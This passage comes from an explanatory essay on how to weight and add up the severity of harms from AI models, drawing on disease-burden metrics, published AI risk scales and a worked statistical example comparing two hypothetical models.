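Finally, a ranking depends on how researchers group the causes. The 2010 study listed cancers by site, and lung cancer ranked highest, in 22nd place. Had the study grouped all cancers together, cancer would have come first. Developers can likewise change the ranking of harms in their own results without changing a single score. If they split fraud into romance scams, fake invoices and phishing, but keep all medical errors together, fraud may disappear from the top of the list.

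Schroeder's count is convincing, although he has to infer the researchers' motives for some choices, such as the grouping. He also rejects the idea that every total contains a value judgement. Someone who measures a flat's floor area assumes that a square foot of closet is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen only if they then choose a flat by area alone. Similarly, adding up years of health doesn't by itself imply that every year is equally valuable. But people use DALYs to decide what to fund, and will use benchmark totals to decide which model to release, and the assumption matters in those decisions.

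### Do death and illness share a unit?

Adding years lost to death to years lived with disability raises a deeper problem. *The disvalue of death in the global burden of disease* (2018) points out that illness happens to a living person, while nobody experiences the years lost to death, because they come after the person has died. If those years are not a burden on anyone, it makes no sense to add them to years of back pain.

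The article considers three replies and defends only one, that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. Illness can be measured in the same way, by comparing a person's health with what it would otherwise have been, so death and illness can be measured in the same unit. The article adds that this reply requires rethinking how to count deaths at the beginning of life.

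The reply also works for a score that compares the outcome of each model output with what would have followed a competent, harmless answer. It justifies putting a death and an injury on the same scale, but raters still have to decide how many years of blindness equal one year of lost life.

### What a total can't decide

If a total were as good as it could be, a funder might divide its budget in proportion to it, so that a disease responsible for 10 percent of the burden gets 10 percent of the money. Philip Kitcher and other philosophers have defended roughly this rule for medical research, provided that the diseases are equally tractable, because diseases of the poor get far less than their share.

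Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, agrees that the present distribution is unfair but objects to the rule. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37 percent of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together 3.8 percent. The rule would give the two groups nearly equal funding, although a person with malaria typically loses much more health than a person with back pain. Joseph Millum has proposed giving extra weight to severe conditions, which would require someone to decide how much.

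Wang also argues that burden estimates assign each loss to a disease and so draw attention away from causes such as poor living conditions, which contribute to many diseases at once. AI developers could make the same mistake if one flaw in training causes errors in ten categories of harm. Each category may look too small to bother with, even though the flaw is the most important thing to fix.

The final decision about which harm to work on should depend on how much harm the same effort would remove. If fraud contributes 1,000 points to a model's total and medical errors contribute 100, a month's work that removes half the medical errors (50 points) is better than one that removes 2 percent of the fraud (20 points). Some health economists have gone further and called burden studies irrelevant, because they think an official only needs to know how much health each extra dollar would buy. *Measuring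 the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* replies that few policy-makers accept this, since they also want to know what harms their populations and how that is changing.

A mismatch between burden and spending is therefore worth questioning, but it doesn't prove that the spending is a mistake. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* found that HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections accounted for 6 percent of the global disease burden and received 34 percent of health aid. The researchers did not call this misallocation, because donors may have good reasons for it, such as fairness or stopping contagion.

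### What makes two kinds of harm equal?

The DALY at least combines only losses of health, while scales for AI harm often cover privacy, money, democracy and physical injury together. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used such a scale in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

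The levels run from negligible to catastrophic and cover ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full definitions. Level 3, "substantial", includes:

- 1 to 99 casualties
- a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million
- a leak of identifiable data about up to a million people
- systematic voter suppression

These harms count as equal only because they are in the same row. Level 2 covers leaks affecting up to 1,000 people and severe injuries without loss of life. An AI system that leaks the records of 1,001 people would therefore rank above one that leaves 50 people paralysed. Some people might defend that order, but the study did not have anyone compare the two.

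The thresholds for deaths and money are not consistent either, if casualties at level 3 means deaths:

| Threshold | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They ask how many deaths would equal voter suppression, and they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They adapted the levels from earlier frameworks and tested them with six experts. They then raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion does not fall into any level. They think fixing the scale would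 take a separate Delphi study. Paired comparisons, such as between the leak and the paralysis, would be a good start.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if no further precautions are taken. These estimates are alarming, but a global breakdown of trust also counts as catastrophic, so they don't mean that each risk has a 10 percent chance of causing a million deaths. Experts may have been thinking of such a breakdown when they gave false information a 12.8 percent chance.

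The study also reports an average level for each risk, which treats the steps between levels as equally large. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe were 21.5, 16.6 and 21.0 percent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these differences may be due to chance. But risks with the same average could differ much more. A risk that is certain to reach level 4 has an average of 4, and so does a risk with equal chances of levels 3 and 5. If levels 3, 4 and 5 meant 10, 10,000 and 10 million deaths, the expected toll would be 10,000 for the first risk and about 5 million for the second.

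When an event causes several kinds of harm, the experts were told to use the highest level. This avoids adding harms that may not share a unit, but harms below the highest level then have no effect on the rating. An accident that kills 50 people is at level 3 whether or not it also costs $50 million and exposes the data of a million people.

### Six levels with an exchange rate

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors trace the steps from a fault to its consequences and estimate how likely and how severe they are. They start their six levels of harm from numbers of deaths and translate these into other losses. The minimum for each level is:

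| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living |

The steps between levels grow from a factor of about 20 between the first two to more than 140 between the last two. In the first three rows, one death is equivalent to $10 million in losses or about 300 people out of work for a year. At those rates, level 4 should start at $400 billion and level 5 at about a billion people out of work for a year. The printed figures for these two thresholds are different and probably misprints, since the paper elsewhere gives losses of $500 billion as an example of level 4. If they were correct, 15,000 people losing their jobs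 for a year would be as bad as 3.5 million deaths.

Stating an exchange rate makes these errors easy to find and lets readers check whether the rate is sensible. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, 300 years of unemployment equal 40 lost years, so each year of unemployment has a weight of 0.13. That is close to the burden study's weight for mild depression. People can argue about whether that weight is too high, which they can't do with a scale that only lists job losses and deaths at the same level. The other columns in the paper's table are harder to check. For example, the table lists both Brexit and the Iraq War at level 4.

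Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity with likelihood to give each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9, then report the highest level in each group of scenarios. They prefer the maximum because an average would let many mild scenarios hide a terrible one. But the maximum is the same for a system with one dangerous scenario as for a system with 50 equally dangerous ones, and fixing 49 of the 50 would not change it. They also warn that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information. Their report card still includes an overall maximum, but it also gives separate results for areas such as infrastructure, governance and public health.

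### Keeping to the order of harms

AI Harmonics, another framework for assessing AI risk, uses only the order of harms, not numerical weights. This avoids having to decide how many leaks equal a death, but someone still has to decide which is worse.

Order alone sometimes settles which of two sets of incidents is worse. The test is to count the incidents at or above each level. Suppose a developer records 40 incidents at level 2 and one at level 4 in the first year, and 50 at level 2 and two at level 4 in the second. The second year has more incidents at or above level 2 (52 against 41) and more at or above level 4 (2 against 1). It therefore has the higher total under any positive weights that increase with the level. To see why, write the total for levels 1 to 4 as:

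total = w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃ + (w₄ − w₃)N₄

Here w is the weight of a level and N is the number of incidents at or above it. None of the differences between weights is negative, so the total can't fall unless at least one N falls.

If the second year instead has 10 incidents at level 2 and three at level 4, it has fewer incidents at or above level 2 than the first year (13 against 41) but more at level 4. The second year is better if one level 4 incident is less severe than 15 level 2 incidents combined, and worse if it is more severe. An ordinal scale can't settle this because it only ranks the levels and doesn't measure how much more severe one is than another.

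The three scales therefore suit different uses:

| Scale | Permits | Does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Reporting how likely each broad level of harm is | Averaging levels, or converting them into deaths |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Very rough totals in deaths or dollars, using the stated exchange rates | Adding the level numbers, or counting scenarios from the maximum |
| AI Harmonics | Ranking harms, and comparing sets of incidents when the counts all point the same way | Totals, or claims that one harm is ten times as bad as another |

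Totals added up from severity levels are very rough because each level covers a wide range. Level 4 of the six-level scale runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths, so two scenarios at that level could differ by a factor of almost 90. An evaluator who has estimated the number of deaths should record the estimate as well as the level, because nobody can recover it from the level later.

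## A worked example: comparing two models by severity

All the data about models A and B in this example are invented. Evaluators ask both models the same 10,000 questions about common medicines and sort the responses by what would happen if the user acted on them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,958 | 9,985 |
| Mild harm | 40 | 10 |
| Severe harm | 2 | 5 |

A produced 42 harmful outputs and B produced 15, so by a plain count A is almost three times as bad. But B has more severe ones. Real models differ in this way too. Jason Wang's *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared 21 models that anyone can download. In 85 of the 210 possible pairs, the two models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different spreads of severity. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked models by which of their answers to medical questions people preferred. Letting clinicians'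 ratings of harmlessness and accuracy override those preferences changed the ranking materially.

### The definition and the two descriptions

The evaluators define severity as how much worse off a person would be if the described outcome happened than if the model had given a competent, harmless answer. They record intent and probability separately. They then write one description for each kind of harmful output:

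- **Mild:** A person feels sick for one day and stays at home. They recover fully.
- **Severe:** A person has bleeding in the stomach and spends three days in hospital. They recover fully after two weeks.

Each description covers one person and includes how long the harm lasts. Neither names the medicine or mentions distress. If one of B's five severe outputs could have killed someone, it would need its own description.

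The definition also covers advice that a model leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a medical benchmark built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80 percent of the severe errors models made on it were omissions, such as not ordering an essential test. If a user describes signs of stomach bleeding and model A doesn't tell them to see a doctor, the evaluators should count that as harm even if everything A wrote was true.

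### A small survey

The evaluators need r, the number of mild outcomes that are as bad as one severe outcome. They can't find it just by asking raters which of the two is worse, because nearly everyone will choose the stomach bleeding. The survey therefore has a set of paired comparisons and a ratio question.

For the comparisons, the evaluators write six more descriptions of intermediate severity, such as an itchy rash that lasts a week. These should describe different kinds of harm, because if they differed only in how long a sickness lasted, nearly all raters would agree on which was worse. In simulations, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found that a scale becomes especially unreliable when more than 91 percent of raters agree about a pair (*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, 2017).

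Eight descriptions make 28 pairs. The evaluators run a pilot to find the rough order, then keep the 7 pairs of neighbours and the 6 pairs that are two places apart. They aim for about 70 percent agreement on neighbours. Pairs two places apart should then get about 85 percent, still below the limit. Each rater answers 15 questions, one for each of the 13 pairs and two repeats to check consistency.

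The evaluators recruit 100 raters per group. If 70 percent of 100 raters call one of two outcomes worse, the 95 percent interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent. With 20 raters it would run from about 50 to 90 percent, so the two outcomes might not differ in severity. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations also show very wide intervals below 20 raters.

An "about equally bad" button would help to identify split opinions, but when Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated one and counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the distances came out too small. The evaluators can avoid this by making raters choose and then asking whether the two outcomes were about equally bad.

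The ratio question is a person trade-off between two changes to a model. One would spare 100 people the severe outcome, and the other would spare a larger number of people the mild one. If a rater can't decide between them when the second would spare 800 people, the rater's r is 8. The interviewer can offer numbers from 100 to 20,000, so raters can express any ratio from 1 to 200. Haagsma and colleagues offered five numbers, equivalent to ratios from 1.5 to 10, which would be too narrow a range here.

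According to *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies*, the burden study's version of this question is most likely too complex for surveys of the general public, so the interviewer is worth the expense.

For these two models, r comes from the ratio question alone. The evaluators use the comparisons to check that raters order the outcomes sensibly and to place the six intermediate outcomes on the scale. If a later test produces an output that causes a rash, the evaluators will know roughly where it falls on the scale. To give it a score, they would also need ratio questions about some of the intermediate outcomes.

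### The totals and the reversal point

If a mild output scores 1 and a severe one scores r, the totals are:

A = 40 + 2r

B = 10 + 5r

They are equal when 40 + 2r = 10 + 5r, so r = 10. Below 10, A is the worse model, and above 10, B is. In general:

reversal point = (A's mild outputs − B's mild outputs) / (B's severe outputs − A's severe outputs)

The evaluators can calculate this before they survey anyone. If nobody could reasonably think r was near 10, they could skip the ratio question.

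The American ratings of online content by Jiang and colleagues give two values of r, 1.88 from the five-point scale and 14.8 when raters could choose any number. Neither belongs in a test of medical advice, but the difference between them shows how much r can depend on the question raters are asked.

Other benchmarks have weights that their designers chose. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness, weights severe, moderate and mild areas of use 3:2:1. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of how securely models write code, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for critical, high and medium severity. Wu and colleagues weight severe, moderate and mild medical errors 24:8:1. With each benchmark's ratio of highest to lowest weight, the totals would be:

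| Source of r | r | A | B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 42 | 15 | A |
| Jiang and colleagues, five-point scale | 1.88 | 43.8 | 19.4 | A |
| *HALF* | 3 | 46 | 25 | A |
| *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* | 4 | 48 | 30 | A |
| Reversal point | 10 | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| Jiang and colleagues, free numbers | 14.8 | 69.6 | 84.0 | B |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 | 88 | 130 | B |

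Wu and colleagues tried a grid of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to keep a leaderboard steady, but it is not evidence about severity, because they did not ask anyone how many mild errors equal a severe one. In this example, B is the worse model when r is 20, 24 or 28, and A is the worse model when r is 2, 3 or 4. An r of 24 and an r of 3 therefore both pass the stability test, even though they rank the models in opposite order.

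The totals also assume that mild and severe outputs are equally likely to lead to harm. Suppose half of the mild outputs would lead to a day of sickness, but only a tenth of the severe ones would lead to bleeding. The expected totals are then 20 + 0.2r and 5 + 0.5r, and the reversal point rises from 10 to 50. This is a good reason to publish the probabilities next to the severity scores.

### Two groups of raters

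The evaluators survey 100 people in each of two countries where both models are widely used. To get an interval for each group's median r, they draw 100 raters at random from the group, allowing repeats, and recalculate the median. They do this at least 500 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. The invented results are:

| | Median r | 95% interval | Total for A | Total for B |
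|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 4 to 9 | 52 | 40 |
| Second group | 14 | 8 to 24 | 68 | 80 |

The first group's whole interval lies below 10, so by its judgement A is worse. The second group's median makes B worse, but its interval includes 10, so its answers don't settle which model is worse. Averaging the two medians would give 10 and suggest that the models are equally harmful, which neither group's median implies.

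### Two severe outputs against five

The intervals for r don't include the uncertainty that comes from having only seven severe outputs. If the two models had equal true rates of each kind of output, chance alone would split the seven severe outputs at least as unevenly as 5 to 2 about 45 percent of the time, but it would split the 50 mild outputs at least as unevenly as 40 to 10 only about once in 40,000 tests. The evaluators can therefore be confident that A produces more mild harm, but not that B produces more severe harm.

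The usual formula for error bars works badly with such small counts. For A's two severe outputs, it gives an interval from −0.8 to 4.8 per 10,000 responses, although a negative number of outputs is impossible. An exact method gives 0.2 to 7.2 for A and 1.6 to 11.7 for B. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends exact or Bayesian methods for small test sets, because the usual intervals contain the true value less often than they should. The same problem arises here, even with 10,000 responses, because severe outputs are so rare.

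The reversal point also depends on how the outputs are sorted. If a grader moves one of A's outputs from mild to severe, it rises from 10 to 14.5, and if the grader moves two, it rises to 28. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three doctors who rated it agreed, and otherwise lowered it by one level. This protects against a single alarmist rater, but it can also hide severe errors. If each doctor independently recognised a truly severe error 80 percent of the time, all three would do so only 51 percent of the time.

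Many evaluators use a language model as the grader, and its instructions can change the counts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one grading model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses graded as harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. The safest and least safe of the six models tested kept their ranks, but some in the middle swapped. Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by almost 40 points, compared with about 4 for chemical and biological requests. A much smaller shift could determine the result when one model has two severe outputs and the other has five. Zhang suggests publishing the range of results over several wordings, and the evaluators could also report how the reversal point varies across them.

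### Reporting the result

*AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends using only the order of harms, but that isn't enough to rank these two models, because A has more harmful outputs overall and B has more severe ones.

Health economists have a better way to make decisions that depend on a disputed exchange rate. They calculate the probability that a treatment is worth its cost at each of many rates, rather than choosing one. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a trial of two treatments for an irregular heartbeat. One was about $5,000 cheaper per patient and seemed to add slightly to survival, though the gain could have been due to chance. The probability that the cheaper treatment was the better choice was 99.9 percent if a year of life was worth $50,000 and never fell below 98 percent at any higher value,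 so people could choose between the treatments without agreeing on what a year of life was worth.

The same calculation for models A and B gives a much less certain result. The table assumes that, before the test, every possible rate of mild and severe outputs was equally likely:

| r | Probability that B does more harm than A |
|---|---|
| 1.88 | Less than 1% |
| 6 (first group's median) | 25% |
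| 10 | 48% |
| 14 (second group's median) | 60% |
| 24 | 72% |
| So large that only severe outputs count | 86% |

This format also avoids a problem with putting an interval around the reversal point. The formula divides by the difference between the two severe counts, and if that difference could be zero, the reversal point could be infinite. Fenwick and colleagues describe the same problem with cost-benefit ratios.

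An honest summary of the test could read:

In 10,000 responses each, model A gave 40 mildly harmful outputs and 2 severely harmful ones, and model B gave 10 mild and 5 severe. B does more harm if one severe output is worse than 10 mild ones. Raters in one country judged a severe output to be 6 times as bad as a mild one (95% interval 4 to 9), and raters in another judged it to be 14 times as bad (8 to 24). We also found too few severe outputs to be confident that B produces more of them, so we do not rank the two models.

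The counts come first so that a reader who would choose a different r can recalculate the totals. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* similarly reports unweighted scores alongside the weighted ones.

A developer may still have to choose one of the models. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give a rule from medical testing, where doctors differ over how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer. The rule is to recommend a test if it gives the best result across the whole range of reasonable preferences. If the developer accepts the first group's range of 4 to 9, B is the better choice throughout. If the range is 4 to 24, neither model is better throughout.

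Vickers and colleagues also argue that someone who has to decide now should take the option with the best expected result, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A person hurrying home should take the bus that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35, even if the evidence for the difference is weak. By that reasoning, a developer who accepts an r of 14 and must decide now should release A, while one who can wait should test more. With 100,000 responses from each model and the same rates, one model would produce 20 severe outputs and the other 50, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 tests.

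### A checklist for someone else's severity score

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, checking whether they measured what they were meant to, and found weaknesses in nearly every one. Its checklist is for designers of new benchmarks, but people can also use it to judge existing ones. The checklist below does the same for severity scores:

| Step | Question | Sign that the step went wrong |
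|---|---|---|
| Definition | What does the score measure, and what does it compare each outcome with? | Raters had only a word such as "harmful", or had to judge severity and probability together |
| Descriptions | What exact text did raters judge? | The text consists of labels, or mentions distress for some harms and not for similar ones |
| Rating method | Do the answers support the arithmetic? | The builder averaged or added ratings from a five-step scale |
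| Anchor | Who decided how many mild harms equal a severe one? | The builder chose the weights, or took them from a different population |
| Raters | Who might have answered differently? | All the raters came from one profession, or were language models that nobody checked against people |
| Agreement | Do groups agree on ratios as well as order? | The only evidence is a high correlation |
| Borrowed weights | If the weights come from punishments, do they also reflect blame? | Two equally damaging outcomes have different weights because one was deliberate |
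| Adding | What counts as one harm? | Splitting an incident into several reports changes the total |
| Counts | How many severe outputs were there, and who sorted them? | There are only a handful, with no interval or grading instructions |
| Comparison | At what ratio would the order reverse? | The result is a single rank |

If the builder has not published the answer to a question, that is a bad sign in itself. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that designers publish their answers and explain any items they skip.

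The benchmark by Wu and colleagues does well on the first question. Its raters judged only medical harm to the patient, using WHO definitions of severity, and scored both harmful advice and harmful omissions. Three doctors rated each action, at least two of them specialists, and their ratings were usually similar. But most of the specialists worked in academic hospitals, and nobody asked them for the ratio of 24 to 1. A hospital choosing between models should therefore rely more on the share of cases with a potentially severe error than on the weighted score. Wu and colleagues report that share separately, and it ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent across models.
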